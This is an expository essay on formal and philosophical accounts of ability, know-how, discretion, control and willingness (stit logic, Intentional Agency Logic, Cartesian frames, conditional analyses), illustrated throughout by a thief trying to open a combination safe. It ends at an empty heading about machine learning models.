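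The thief must also know how long he has. Suppose the guard will be away for four hours, but the thief thinks the guard may be back at any minute. The thief's strategy will work, but he doesn't know that it will.

The search takes many choices, so ◇K_i [i stit: p] doesn't describe it well. Dialling 000 doesn't guarantee that the safe will ever open, since the thief might then go home. We have to consider whole strategies, or treat the entire search as a single choice.

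The thief's memory matters too. Jamroga and Ågotnes work with *memoryless* strategies, which depend only on the present state. If the safe looks the same after each failure, a uniform memoryless strategy prescribes the same number every time, so the thief may keep dialing 000 without ever opening it. To try each number in turn, he must either remember what he has tried or be able to see it, for instance because the dial stays at the last number. Jamroga and Ågotnes leave out memory mainly because logicians believe that no algorithm can always work out what agents with both perfect recall and incomplete information are able to achieve.

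Moore's definition covers the search when it is written as the loop "while the safe is shut, dial the next number". Before each pass, the thief must know whether the safe is still shut and which number comes next. He doesn't need to know at the start how many passes he will make.

### Logics of knowing how

Plans like this one are close to what we ordinarily mean by *knowing how* to do something. The computer scientist Munindar Singh observed that planning researchers had studied the mechanics of know-how but not its logic. His own logic starts from the idea that intelligence shows itself in effective action. Roughly, an agent that reacts one step at a time knows how to achieve p if it already knows that p is true, or if it can take an action that, whatever its outcome, leaves it knowing how to achieve p.

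In 2015, Yanjing Wang proposed a logic with a single operator for "the agent knows how to achieve φ given ψ". This is true if there is one plan that the agent can carry out from every state where ψ holds and that always ends in a state where φ holds. Let ψ be "the thief is at the dial" and φ be "the safe is open". If the thief has only one attempt, no plan works from every state where he is at the dial, so he doesn't know how to open the safe. Wang's operator has the same order of "some" and "every" as ◇K_i [i stit: p], but it concerns whole plans.

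In 2017, Fervari, Herzig, Li and Wang extended the approach from fixed sequences of actions to strategies, in which later actions can depend on what the agent finds out. *Distributed Knowing How* (2025) is about know-how that is spread over a group, as when each robber has part of the number.

Philosophers disagree about whether knowing how to do something implies being able to do it. Young (2015), in *Knowledge how, ability, and the type-token distinction*, tries to reconcile the two sides by distinguishing types of action from their tokens. On this view, someone who knows how to do something must be able to perform that type of action, but may be unable to perform a particular token of it. The thief behind the grille, who still knows how to open safes, would be an example.

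Moore uses a narrower notion of knowledge. He imagines someone who knows everything about musical notation and fingering but can't play the piano for lack of practice. He treats skill as one of the physical preconditions for an action, not as knowledge. This separates the thief's shaking hands from his ignorance of the number, but it also means that Moore's "knowing what action to take" covers only part of what we normally call knowing how.

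### Knowledge, belief and having the thought

So far we have required knowledge, but an agent can also act on a belief. Take the thief whose dream convinced him that the number is 417, and another whose dream convinced him that it is 200. Each believes of a particular setting that it would open the safe. The first will open it because his number is right, even if his belief doesn't count as knowledge.

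Whether true belief is enough depends on the question. If the guard wants to know whether the safe will be open in a minute, he needs to know only what the thief believes and whether it is true. If he wants to know how dangerous the thief is to other safes, the source of the belief also matters, because dreams usually won't supply the right number. The thief who dreamed, wrongly, that the number was 200 is worse off than a thief with no opinion, who would try every setting if he had enough time.

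Logics based on possible worlds also credit agents with too much knowledge. Suppose the thief has a note saying the combination is three times the 34th prime number. The 34th prime is 139, so the combination is 417 in every world that fits the note. By the definition of K_i, he knows that dialling 417 would open the safe, even if he has only ten seconds and can't work out the number in that time.

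Moore recognised this limitation. Most people know that 2 is even, but they have to deduce that 38,194,604 is. He also distinguished being able to check whether a number solves an equation from being able to find a solution, which may be far harder. Neither distinction appears in his logic.

Some logicians deal with part of the problem by adding *awareness*, which in their technical sense means having a possibility in mind at all. In a system that Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern published in the 1980s, an agent knows something *explicitly* if it is true in every world the agent can't rule out and the agent is also aware of it. Awareness in this sense differs from awareness of an opportunity, which requires knowing or believing that a particular action would work.

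Suppose the thief sees the clerk push the safe door shut and walk away without turning the dial. What he has seen implies that the safe is unlocked, but this doesn't occur to him, and he starts dialling 000. He has no opinion about whether pulling the handle would work, so he doesn't doubt that it would.

Asking him "Have you tried the handle?" would be enough to make him aware of the option, and he could work out the rest. But asking a thief "Have you considered the right number?" wouldn't help if he doesn't know the number. A lack of awareness is therefore often easier to fix than a lack of knowledge, but at the moment of choice it can be just as effective at keeping an agent from its goal.

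### Does ignorance only prevent intentional opening?

One could say that the thief who doesn't know the number can still open the safe, but can't open it *intentionally*. In Mele's terms, he would have the simple ability to open it. Ordinary speech gives this view some support, because "can" doesn't always require knowledge. We warn parents that a toddler can lock herself in the bathroom, even if she has no idea what the latch does.

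However, if simple ability were the only ability that mattered, a bank would have no reason to change the combination of its safe when a clerk leaves. Suppose the bank changes the number from 417 to 582. Both before and after the change, exactly one of the 1,000 settings opens the safe, and the former clerk can dial that setting. His simple ability to open the safe is the same as before.

A defender of the simple ability can reply that the bank has taken away the clerk's ability to open the safe intentionally. This reply is consistent, but the defender then concedes that the ability the bank cares about depends on knowledge, as does the ability that matters to a planner deciding whether to rely on the clerk. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether "can" should refer to the simple ability or the intentional one.

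The toddler is different because almost any fumbling with the latch may lock the door. If locking it required a three-digit code, nobody would give the warning. Ignorance counts against "can" to the extent that success depends on picking the right action among many wrong ones. If 999 of the 1,000 settings opened the safe, most of us would say that the thief could open it on his first attempt, even if he didn't know which setting would fail. Yet ◇K_i [i stit: open] would still be false, just as it is for a thief with one chance in a thousand, because he wouldn't *know* of any particular setting that it would work.

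## When is the outcome at the agent's discretion?

A thief who knows the combination can open the safe, but he has discretion over the outcome only if he can settle, knowingly and by his own choice, *whether* it opens. Lorini and colleagues designed Intentional Agency Logic (IAL) to capture the "knowingly" condition. They hold that the power to achieve a result requires both an objective capability and discretion, by which they mean the agent's belief that it has the capability. This is weaker than settling whether the result comes about, since the agent need not be able to prevent it.

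### How Intentional Agency Logic works

In IAL, each world fixes what every agent does at the moment. Its alternatives are the other combinations of actions that the agents could perform. The formulas [i:a]p, Does_i p and Bel_i p mean the same as in the first section, and there are two new ones:

- ⟨i:a⟩p means that i does a and p will be true afterwards.
- Goal_i p means that i has decided to pursue p.

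The formula ⟨i:a⟩⊤ means only that i does a. The similar formula in KARO meant that i has the opportunity to do a, which in IAL is ◇⟨i:a⟩⊤. If i does a, then Does_i p is defined to be true exactly when p follows in every alternative in which i does a. So a thief who dials 417 brings it about that the safe opens only if nobody else could have stopped it from opening.

Four of the constraints on these models matter here. Agents are independent, as in stit logic. Each agent does exactly one action at a time, so standing still has to count as an action. Actions are intentional, in the sense that if i does a, then i does a in every world that i intends. If i believes p in some alternative, then i believes that p is true in some alternative (◇Bel_i p → Bel_i ◇p). The model condition behind this last principle implies that the thief finds the same situations plausible whatever he dials, so he learns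 nothing about the lock by choosing a number.

It follows that an agent does an action if and only if it intends to. Suppose a thief intends to dial 417 but dials 418. Because he does only what he intends, he dials 418 in every world that he intends. But he also dials 417 in all those worlds, and nobody can do two things at once. IAL requires intentions to be consistent, so there can be no such thief. Similarly, an agent does an action if and only if it believes it is doing that action. A thief who dials 417 always believes he is dialling 417, though he may not believe he is opening the safe.

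IAL therefore cannot represent a thief whose hand slips, unless we describe his action as "try to dial 417". In an earlier version from 2007, Lorini and colleagues let agents do several actions at once, so an agent can intend to raise an arm and fail because someone blocks it. In that version, agent i has the *power to* do action a if i can do a and □(Goal_i ⟨i:a⟩⊤ → ⟨i:a⟩⊤), meaning that i would succeed in doing a if it intended to, no matter what the others did. In the later version, the second condition holds for every action.

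### The power to achieve a result

Let K_i again stand for correct belief, so that K_i p is Bel_i p ∧ p. We might try to define i's power to achieve p as K_i ◇Does_i p. Lorini and colleagues reject this because of an agent who faces two closed doors and knows only that one of them hides a treasure. Their definition is

PowerOf(i, p) =def ◇K_i Does_i p

In words, the agent has some action such that, if it chose that action, it would correctly believe that it was ensuring p. ◇ and K_i appear in the same order as in Broersen's formula for epistemic ability.

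This power implies K_i ◇Does_i p, but not the other way round. It also has a property that most powers lack in ordinary life:

PowerOf(i, p) ↔ K_i PowerOf(i, p)

The right-hand side implies the left because correct beliefs are true. For the other direction:

1. Suppose ◇K_i Does_i p. Whoever correctly believes something also correctly believes that they do, so ◇K_i K_i Does_i p.
2. If an agent correctly believes something in one alternative, it correctly believes that this is true in some alternative. So K_i ◇K_i Does_i p, which is K_i PowerOf(i, p).

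So nobody has this power without realising it, but an agent can mistakenly believe it has the power. In the next table, the right number is 417, each thief has one attempt, and nobody interferes.

| Thief | K_i ◇Does_i open | ◇Bel_i Does_i open | PowerOf(i, open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that the number is 417 | true | true | true |
| Doesn't know the number | true | false | false |
| Is convinced that it is 200 | true | true | false |
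| Is convinced that any number works | true | true | true |

The thief who is convinced that the number is 200 correctly believes that some setting opens the safe, and he has a particular setting in mind, but it is the wrong one. If he dialled 200, he would falsely believe that he was opening the safe. If he dialled 417, the correct number, he would expect the safe to stay shut. He therefore lacks the power to open it, although he believes that he has it.

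The last thief is a problem for the definition. Suppose he has read that safes of this model have a fault and open at any setting, but this one works properly. He believes that each of the 1,000 settings would open the safe, but only 417 would. In the alternative where he dials 417, he therefore correctly believes that he is opening the safe. By the definition he has the power to open it, although he has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so if he picks a number at random.

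So the definition requires true belief, which isn't enough for discretion. Requiring knowledge instead would exclude this thief, because his belief about 417 rests on a mistake about the lock. But it would also exclude the thief who dreamed, correctly, that the number was 417, and he will certainly open the safe if he wants to. A smaller change is to add □(Bel_i Does_i p → Does_i p), so that every action the agent believes would work really would. This excludes the thief who believes any number will work, but not the dreamer.

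False beliefs cause another difficulty in IAL. One of its axioms is that if an agent believes that p will be true after it does a, then it believes p once it has done a. The axiom is meant to rule out forgetting, but it also rules out surprise. If the thief is convinced that the combination is 200, then after dialling it he must believe that the safe is open, even if he is looking at a shut door. The 2007 version doesn't include this axiom.

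Lorini and colleagues acknowledge that IAL covers only single actions and their results at the next moment. A thief with the number on a piece of paper in his pocket doesn't have the power to open the safe, because he can't both learn the number and dial it in a single action. But he has the power to give himself that power by reading the paper, which is written PowerOf(i, PowerOf(i, open)). Nesting the operator handles plans with a fixed number of steps. A plan such as "dial the next number until the safe opens" would require an operator for repeating an action, which Lorini and colleagues suggest adding.

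### Results that would happen anyway

Like Chellas's operator, this definition credits every agent with the power to achieve that 2 + 2 = 4. The 2007 definition has an extra clause to prevent this:

Power(i, p) =def ◇K_i Does_i p ∧ K_i ¬□Xp

As before, X means "at the next moment". The clause requires i to believe correctly that p is not bound to happen. The later version omits it, which changes what an agent has the power to achieve. Suppose the shopkeeper knows that the timer is about to open his safe and that nobody can stop it. Under the later definition, he has the power to achieve that the safe is open, but under the 2007 definition he doesn't.

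The extra clause is still not enough for discretion, because it requires that the safe might stay shut, but not that the agent could *keep* it shut. Suppose a thief has the number, and his partner stands beside him, ready to dial 417 if he doesn't. The partner could still change his mind, so the safe might stay shut. The thief then has power over its opening in the 2007 sense, but if he decides to leave the safe alone, his partner will probably open it anyway.

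The 2007 version also defines *effective power*, for cases where one of the agent's actions is both sufficient and necessary for the result. The example is a judge who can imprison a defendant by sentencing him, where the defendant will stay out of prison unless the judge sentences him. To have effective power over p by doing a, the agent must have the power to achieve p by doing a and correctly believe that p will be false if it doesn't do a. Such an agent can also prevent p by not doing a.

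But this definition makes effective power depend on a single action. Suppose a thief can open a safe either by dialling the number or with a key, and nobody else can open it. He can determine whether it opens, but neither action is necessary for opening it, so he has no effective power. If he drops the key down a well, dialling becomes necessary and he acquires effective power, although he can now do less. To describe discretion, we should ask whether the agent can secure an outcome and whether it can prevent it, without requiring both to depend on a single action.

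### Ensuring, preventing and controlling

The theory of Cartesian frames separates these questions. In *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a frame over a set W of possible worlds consists of a set A of acts available to an agent, a set E of states of its environment, and a function that assigns a world a·e to each act a and state e. We can draw it as a grid whose rows are acts, whose columns are states and whose entries are worlds. The theory takes it as basic that the agent can freely choose any row. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition that an agent has the power to make true "if he pleases".

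An outcome is a set S of worlds. Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, gives these definitions:

- S is *ensurable* if there is an act a such that a·e is in S for every e.
- S is *preventable* if there is an act a such that a·e is outside S for every e.
- S is *controllable* if it is both ensurable and preventable.

The thief with the number has a partner, who either goes home or stays and opens the safe if the thief doesn't.

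| | Partner stays | Partner goes home |
|---|---|---|
| **Thief dials 417** | thief opens the safe | thief opens the safe |
| **Thief holds back** | partner opens the safe | safe stays shut |

| Outcome | Can the thief ensure it? | Can he prevent it? | Does he control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief opens the safe | yes | yes | yes |
| The partner opens the safe | no | yes | no |
| The safe is open | yes | no | no |
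| The safe stays shut | no | yes | no |

The thief controls whether *he* opens the safe, but not whether it is open. A priest hearing his confession may care only about the first, while the owner of the money will care about the second. Garrabrant and colleagues study how to move between more and less detailed sets of worlds, for example from worlds that specify Amy's lunch and the colour of her socks to worlds that specify only her lunch. If we merge the two worlds in which someone opens the safe, only "open" and "shut" are left. The thief can ensure that the safe is open but not that it is shut, so he no longer controls either outcome. An agent can therefore have discretion over a detailed outcome and lose it when we describe the outcome more coarsely.

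Control also depends on which columns we include. The slides *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) describe someone who decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather. She controls whether she has an umbrella. If she can check the weather first, she also controls whether her umbrella matches it. If we add a column in which a meteor strikes before she is born, every row has the same entry in that column. She then cannot prevent any outcome that includes the meteor or ensure any outcome that excludes it, so she controls nothing.

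*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* deals with this by saying that she has control *on the assumption* that there is no meteor. We need a similar assumption for the thief. If we include a column in which an earthquake bursts the safe, he can't keep it shut, and if we include one in which the bolt jams, he can't open it. When we say that an outcome is at someone's discretion, we set aside circumstances like these.

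The columns can also represent what the agent doesn't know. If the thief doesn't know the number, we could draw 1,000 columns, one for each number that might be right. No row opens the safe in every column, so he can't ensure that it opens, though he can keep it shut by leaving the dial alone. If we draw only the column in which 417 is right, he can ensure either outcome. So whether control requires awareness depends on what the columns represent. Using only the columns that the agent finds plausible isn't enough, because the thief who is wrongly convinced that the number is 200 would then count as controlling whether the safe opens. PowerOf avoids this by also requiring the same act to work in the actual situation.

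In this theory, an agent can *observe* whether S is true if, for any two of its acts, it also has the option of doing one if S is true and the other if S is false. No agent can both control and observe the same outcome, as long as there is at least one column. Suppose the thief could do both with "the safe will be open". He would then have the option "if it will be open, do what keeps it shut, and if it will be shut, do what opens it". If he took that option, the safe would be open if and only if it was shut, which is impossible. So an agent with discretion over an outcome can't base its choice on whether that outcome will occur.

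### Knowing how to do either

We can now combine control with awareness. An agent has discretion over p if it has the power to achieve p and the power to achieve ¬p:

PowerOf(i, p) ∧ PowerOf(i, ¬p)

We should add the repair for agents who trust too many of their options, both for p and for ¬p. The clause about inevitable results is then unnecessary, because an agent that correctly believes it can ensure ¬p also correctly believes that p isn't inevitable.

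Awareness matters both for bringing an outcome about and for preventing it. A thief who has a safe's dial to himself but doesn't know the number controls whether the safe opens, since one setting opens it and the others leave it shut. He can knowingly keep it shut by walking away, but he can open it only by luck. It therefore makes sense to bribe him to keep the safe shut, but not to open it.

If an agent has discretion over p, the other agents can't bring about either p or ¬p, even if they all act together. This follows because in IAL, as in stit logic, if one agent can bring about p, another can't bring about ¬p, and Lorini and colleagues prove the same for groups with no members in common. Suppose two clerks each have a key to a safe. If either key opens it, each clerk can open it but can't keep it shut alone. If both keys are needed, each clerk can keep it shut but can't open it alone.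 In both cases, the clerks have discretion together but not individually.

The clerks who need both keys also depend on each other. In IAL, j *depends* on i for p if j wants p to be true and the other agents can't ensure it without i's cooperation. So whatever the others do, i has some response that would stop p, but which response works may depend on what they do. Suppose a gang wants to enter a vault through one of its two doors, and a guard has time to bolt only one. He would keep them out by bolting the door they choose, so they depend on him. But if he can't see which door they choose, he can't make sure that they stay out, so their dependence on him doesn't give him discretion over whether they get in.

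### How much control does a duty require?

We normally require less than discretion before we say that someone ought to do something. Van Berkel and Lyon order several readings of "ought implies can" by how much influence each requires the agent to have. Let p be what the agent ought to bring about, here "the safe is open", and let [i] be Chellas's operator, "i sees to it that".

| What "can" requires | Formula | A thief who meets this condition but not the next |
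|---|---|---|
| Violability: p might be false | ◇¬p | The bolt has rusted solid. |
| Opportunity: p might be true or false | ◇p ∧ ◇¬p | He is behind a grille, and a clerk is at the dial. |
| Ability and opportunity | ◇[i]p ∧ ◇¬p | His partner may open the safe if he doesn't. |
| Control | ◇[i]p ∧ ◇[i]¬p | He has the dial to himself but doesn't know the number. |
| Knowing control | ◇K_i[i]p ∧ ◇K_i[i]¬p | |

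The last line is not one of van Berkel and Lyon's readings. They note that "ability" can mean know-how or technical skill, but they use it only to mean having a choice that guarantees the result.

They also consider a reading on which the agent must be able to *refrain* from doing its duty, ◇[i]¬[i]p. This is meant to be stronger than violability, since a duty to open a window can be violated by a gust of wind that shuts it, without any choice by the agent. But the two conditions are equivalent with Chellas's operator. If p is false in some alternative, the choice that i makes there doesn't guarantee p, so by making that choice i sees to it that [i]p is false.

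The philosopher Michael Stocker said that acting freely requires being able to do an act and being able not to do it. Van Berkel and Lyon take him to support the control reading, but they point out that if "able not to do it" means only being able to refrain, his condition reduces to ability and opportunity. The thief with the partner, for example, is able to refrain from opening the safe but isn't able to bring it about that the safe stays shut.

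They suspect that control is too strong a condition for having a duty. The order "Don't draw a red card" supports this, since the player can obey it but has no sure way of breaking it. Their formal version of the control principle applies only to obligations that the agent can violate by its own choice, which excludes such cases. Half of the principle is then true by definition, and they accept that their treatment may seem ad hoc.

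So an agent can have a duty to bring about an outcome that isn't at its discretion. Ability and opportunity, perhaps with awareness, seem to be enough for a duty. Control matters more when we ask who an outcome depends on.

### Frankfurt's objection

In 1969 Harry Frankfurt argued that people can be responsible for what they did even if they couldn't have done otherwise. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. He watches Jones, and if it becomes clear that Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will make him decide in favour of it, by a threat, a potion or direct manipulation of his brain. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is fully responsible, although he couldn't have done otherwise.

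Suppose Jones knows the combination to the safe and opens it. He can't keep the safe shut, but he opens it knowingly and because he wants to, and Black contributes nothing. If Frankfurt is right, it may seem wrong to require that Jones be able both to open the safe and to keep it shut for the outcome to be at his discretion.

The case is awkward for several of the definitions. If Black's plan is certain to work, the safe opens on every history, so by the deliberative stit operator Jones doesn't see to it that the safe opens. Anyone who uses that operator to assign responsibility must conclude that he isn't responsible for the opening. He also has no power over the opening under the 2007 definition, because the safe was bound to open, but he does under the later one. IAL doesn't distinguish between Jones deciding for himself and Black making the decision for him, since in both cases Jones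 intends to dial 417 and dials it. Frankfurt proposed that people aren't responsible for what they did if they did it *only because* they couldn't have done otherwise. To apply this, we need to know why Jones acted, and we can't learn that from a list of his options.

Defenders of the original principle, among them David Widerker, Carl Ginet and Robert Kane, reply with a dilemma. Black must rely on some sign of what Jones is about to decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, something had already determined what Jones would do, and those who think responsibility requires alternatives won't agree that he is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided differently after giving the sign, so he had an alternative. Others have answered with cases in which nothing determines the decision and yet the agent has no alternative, and philosophers still debate whether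 these cases work.

However this debate turns out, the safe's opening wasn't at Jones's discretion. Even if he could have begun to decide against opening it, Black would have stepped in and it would still have opened. Frankfurt's case may show that people can be responsible for an outcome that isn't at their discretion. Responsibility concerns how the safe actually came to be open, while discretion concerns whether its being open depended on Jones. If the owner had paid Jones to stay away and Jones had meant to keep his word, the owner would still have lost the money unless he had also paid Black.

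## Does an agent that is unwilling still have the capability?

A thief who has promised his daughter that he will stop stealing still knows the combination to a safe, and his hands are still steady. Most people would say that he can open the safe but won't. One explanation is that he *would* open it if he tried.

Philosophers have turned this idea into a definition, the *conditional analysis* of ability. *Abilities*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states it this way: an agent has the ability to do something if and only if it would do it if it tried. Other versions replace "tried" with "chose", "decided" or "intended". The idea goes back at least to David Hume, who in 1748 described liberty as "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will". G. E. Moore took it up in 1912.

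On this analysis, agents keep capabilities they don't use, because what they would do if they tried doesn't depend on whether they try. But an outcome that merely might happen doesn't count as something the agent can bring about, because it has to follow from the agent's will. The analysis gives plausible answers for most of our thieves.

| Thief | What would happen if he tried to open the safe | Can he open it? |
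|---|---|---|
| Knows the number, but has promised not to steal | He would dial 417 and the safe would open. | yes |
| Knows the number, but his hands shake | He would miss 417. | no |
| Knows the number, but is behind a grille | He would not reach the dial. | no |
| Is at the dial, but doesn't know the number | He would dial some number, almost certainly a wrong one. | no, or no definite answer |

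The definition doesn't mention skill, opportunity or knowledge, but a thief who lacks any of them would probably fail if he tried.

The last line depends on what "would" means. According to Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals, "if A were true, B would be true" holds if B is true in the *closest* world where A is true, the one most like the actual world. If the thief never tries, there may be no fact about which number he would have dialled, and so no fact about which world is closest. Mandelkern and colleagues treat such conditionals as neither determinately true nor determinately false. They count this in favour of the analysis, because people hesitate to say either that a small child can hit the bullseye on her next throw or that she can't.

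### Agents who can't try, and agents who try and miss

Keith Lehrer published the best-known counterexample in 1968. Someone offers a man a bowl of red candy, but he has a pathological aversion to it, perhaps because the pieces remind him of drops of blood. If he had chosen to take one, he would have taken one. But he can't bring himself to choose to take one, so he is unable to take one. In a variant, a man in a coma can't go for a walk, even though he would if he tried, since he would have to be conscious to try.

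A defender might deny that the first man, whom Mandelkern and colleagues call Larry, would succeed if he tried, because his phobia might make him snatch his hand back at the last moment. This reply doesn't help with the man in the coma. A defender might also say that Larry has the ability in a non-psychological sense, because nothing is wrong with his arm. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that our ordinary notion of ability seems to include psychological requirements as well as physical ones.

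Christopher Peacocke proposed adding a second condition, that the agent's trying must not be a remote possibility. Roughly, a possibility is remote if we can reasonably rely on its not happening. Larry's trying to take a candy is remote, so he lacks the ability. But suppose his aversion is a mood that comes and goes unpredictably. While the mood lasts, he is just as unable to take a candy, but we can no longer rely on his not trying, so he meets Peacocke's condition.

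Larry's case is different from ordinary unwillingness, although English speakers sometimes use the same words for both. In an example from Mandelkern and colleagues, Ann invites John to dinner, and he says he isn't able to go because he is seeing a movie. He is going alone, just because he wants to see it. What he says seems true, yet he would get to dinner if he tried. The thief who made a promise might say "I can't" in the same way. But Ann can answer that John is able to come, since he only has to skip the movie, and John would probably have to agree. Telling Larry that he only has to reach into the bowl would not show that he can take a candy.

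The conditional analysis also has trouble with agents who try and fail. J. L. Austin describes a golfer who misses an easy putt that he could have holed. Because the golfer tried, the closest world in which he tries is the actual one, and there he misses. The analysis therefore implies that he couldn't have holed the putt.

Mandelkern and colleagues think that "he was able to make that shot at that time" can be true of the golfer. That would rule out the reply that he kept his standing ability to hole putts like this one and lacked only the ability to hole it on this occasion. They also give a case in which trying is the obstacle. A healthy man can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and it would become abnormal.

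### Some action that would do it

Mandelkern and colleagues keep the conditional but change what the agent has to try. According to their *act conditional analysis*, an agent can do something if and only if there is some *practically available* action such that, if the agent tried to do that action, it would do the thing. In symbols, let A_i be the set of actions practically available to i, and let > mean "if ... were true, ... would be true". Then

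i can do x if and only if, for some a in A_i, (i tries to do a) > (i does x).

Here a may be x itself, but it doesn't have to be. The man can breathe normally because he would do so if he tried to work on a paper.

The change also matters for what agents can't avoid. Suppose an electrician has swapped the wires in an elevator with only two buttons, so that "1" leads to the basement and "B" to the ground floor. John doesn't know this and is about to press one of them. If he tried to avoid the ground floor, he would press "B" and end up there, and if he tried to avoid the basement, he would press "1" and end up there. By the simple conditional analysis, he can avoid neither the ground floor nor the basement, which is absurd. By the new analysis, he cannot avoid the ground floor only if *every* available action would take him there, and pressing "1" would take him to the basement.

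Much depends on which actions are practically available. As a rule of thumb, Mandelkern and colleagues count an action as available if the agent could reasonably decide on it as a way of doing the thing in question, or as a way of not doing it. This normally requires the agent to know that the action is such a way, given some description of the situation. The description can be *subjective*, including only what the agent knows, or *objective*, including all the relevant facts.

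| Case | An available action that would do it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Larry and the red candy | none, because taking one isn't available to him | can't |
| A golfer whose ball a gust blows off course, described objectively | aiming to the right of a certain tree | could have made the shot |
| The thief without the number, described subjectively | none that would definitely open the safe | no definite answer |
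| The same thief, described objectively | dialling 417 | can |

The golfer could have made the shot because he only had to aim further right. A poor golfer couldn't have, because even with all the facts he would probably have missed when he tried to aim there. But this explanation applies only if the golfer lacked some information or didn't try the right action. If he knew exactly what to do, tried to do it and was too tired to carry it out, Mandelkern and colleagues agree that he couldn't make *that* shot, although he may still have the standing ability to make shots of that kind. They think a success rate of about half may be enough for the standing ability when the shot is difficult.

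Their own version of the safe has 100 buttons, one of which wins a prize. Lizzie may press only one button and doesn't know which one wins. To bring out the subjective reading, they put her in a plane that is losing height, where one button turns on the autopilot and the others ignite the fuel. If the crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot and Lizzie answers "I can!", the crew will rightly blame her when they find out that she doesn't know which button to press. But in the prize case, a bystander who knows the winning button might say that Lizzie can win, since she just has to press the seventh button. The subjective reading resembles the epistemic ability of stit logic, and the objective reading the causal ability.

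"He can dial 417" is plainly true of the ignorant thief and "he can open the safe" is not, even though in this situation dialling 417 *is* opening the safe. Mandelkern and colleagues explain the difference by saying that mentioning a particular number makes dialling it one of the available actions. This means we can talk someone into accepting that the thief can open the safe by arguing that he can dial 000, he can dial 001, and so on, and that one of these numbers is right, so he can dial the right one. The argument is valid on their account, but a similar argument about Lizzie would not help the crew of the plane, who need to know whether she can do it on the subjective reading.

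The rule of thumb is less convincing for Larry. Mandelkern and colleagues say that it would not be reasonable for him to decide to take a candy. But if someone offered him a million dollars to take one, it would be reasonable and he would know how, yet he still couldn't. They also suggest a better explanation, which is that his phobia is so strong that we don't take seriously the possibility of his trying. They concede that what is reasonable for an agent may depend on its abilities, and say that they want to clarify ability, not reduce it to something else. We can therefore use the analysis to identify which actions matter once we know what an agent is able to try, but not to determine when an agent is able to try.

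### What willingness adds

People who depend on an agent need to know more than what it can do. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Principles of Trust for MAS*, analysed trust as a set of beliefs and goals, for use in systems of several interacting agents. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, later put the theory into logical notation. As they present it, i trusts j to do action a in order to achieve p if and only if:

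- i has the goal p,
- i believes that j is *capable* of doing a,
- i believes that j has the *power* to achieve p by doing a, and
- i believes that j *intends* to do a.

The second and third conditions cover the agent's situation, and there is no separate condition for opportunity. A seller j who has to post a parcel isn't capable of sending it if he is ill, and he has no power to get it to the buyer if the postal workers are on strike.

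Suppose a shopkeeper's safe has jammed on the day he has to pay his staff, and a locksmith is standing in front of it with a drill. He wants to know whether it will be open by noon. Let j be the locksmith and ⊥ a statement that is always false. Three facts matter:

1. She can drill the lock. In symbols, this is ¬[j:drill]⊥, since [j:drill]⊥ would mean that drilling it has no possible outcome.
2. If she drills the lock, the safe will be open, or [j:drill]open.
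3. She intends to drill it now.

From the first two facts, it follows that she can open the safe, but not that it will be open by noon. She may have just discovered that the shopkeeper never paid her last bill. The third fact fills this gap. Herzig and colleagues say that an agent's capability and intention together entail that it will do the action, or will at least attempt it. If she does drill the lock, the second fact tells us that the safe will be open. If her intention guarantees only an attempt, we also need to assume that the drill won't slip. (In Intentional Agency Logic this gap doesn't arise, because agents always do what they intend.)

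If the locksmith puts down her drill over the unpaid bill, only her willingness changes. The shopkeeper should stop expecting his safe to be open by noon, but he has no reason to think she is any less able to open it. If the definition of "can" included willingness, "she can open it, but she won't" would be a contradiction.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) argue in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* that doubts about someone's competence and doubts about their willingness lead to different predictions and call for different precautions. On their view, the shopkeeper needs to know more than the probability that the safe will be open. Suppose a trainee and the locksmith are each as likely to fail as to succeed, the trainee because he may not know how to open the safe and the locksmith because she may refuse. The shopkeeper could change the locksmith's mind by paying what he owes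 her, but paying the trainee more would not teach him to drill a lock by noon.

Willingness can also be conditional. Herzig and colleagues distinguish trust in what someone will do here and now from trust in what they would do under certain conditions. The second kind depends on whether j would intend to do a if those conditions held. They call j willing to do a *for* i if j intends to do it whenever j believes that i wants it done, and *obedient* if j intends to do it whenever j believes that j is obliged to. The thief who made a promise isn't willing to open the safe for his old gang, but he might be willing to open it for his daughter, and he is equally capable of opening it in both cases.

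### An agent that could not come to want it

In a 1972 paper on social power, the philosopher Alvin Goldman started from the idea that powerful people get what they want. But people can also get what they want by luck, or because they want only what was going to happen anyway, so an account of power has to be conditional. Roughly, an agent has power over an outcome when it would happen if the agent wanted it to, and would not happen if the agent wanted it not to.

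The first part excludes the thief who doesn't know the number, because wanting the safe open won't open it. The second part excludes the shopkeeper whose safe opens by timer, because it would open even if he wanted it to stay shut. The account also gives the right answer for one kind of phobia. If Larry desperately wants a red candy, perhaps to win a bet, and still can't reach for it, then wanting one isn't enough for him to get one.

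But a phobia or a loyalty may also prevent an agent from wanting something at all. A clerk might be so devoted to his bank that he could never want its safe open at night, even though he knows the combination and works there alone after dark. The safe would be open if he wanted it open and shut if he wanted it shut. So on Goldman's account he has power over whether the safe is open, although we may doubt that he can let a gang of robbers in.

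Donald Davidson's account of what an agent can do intentionally has the same difficulty. He thought the conditional analysis went wrong by using verbs such as "try" and "choose", because we can always ask whether the agent can try or choose. He suggested instead that an agent can do something intentionally if it would do it given beliefs and desires that made doing it rational. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, someone with Larry's aversion may be unable to have the desire.

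In the clerk's case, the conditional describes his position. Anyone with his job and knowledge who wanted to open the safe could do so, so the bank should worry about who replaces him. But the gang has no way to use *this* clerk, and for their purposes he might as well be behind a grille. The thief who promised his daughter to go straight is different, because a large enough bribe or a sick relative might make him want to open the safe. We can use the conditional to judge what a merely unwilling agent is capable of, because something could change its mind. If nothing could, the conditional may still be true, but the agent will never bring the outcome about in this way.

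### What stands in for trying in a machine learning model

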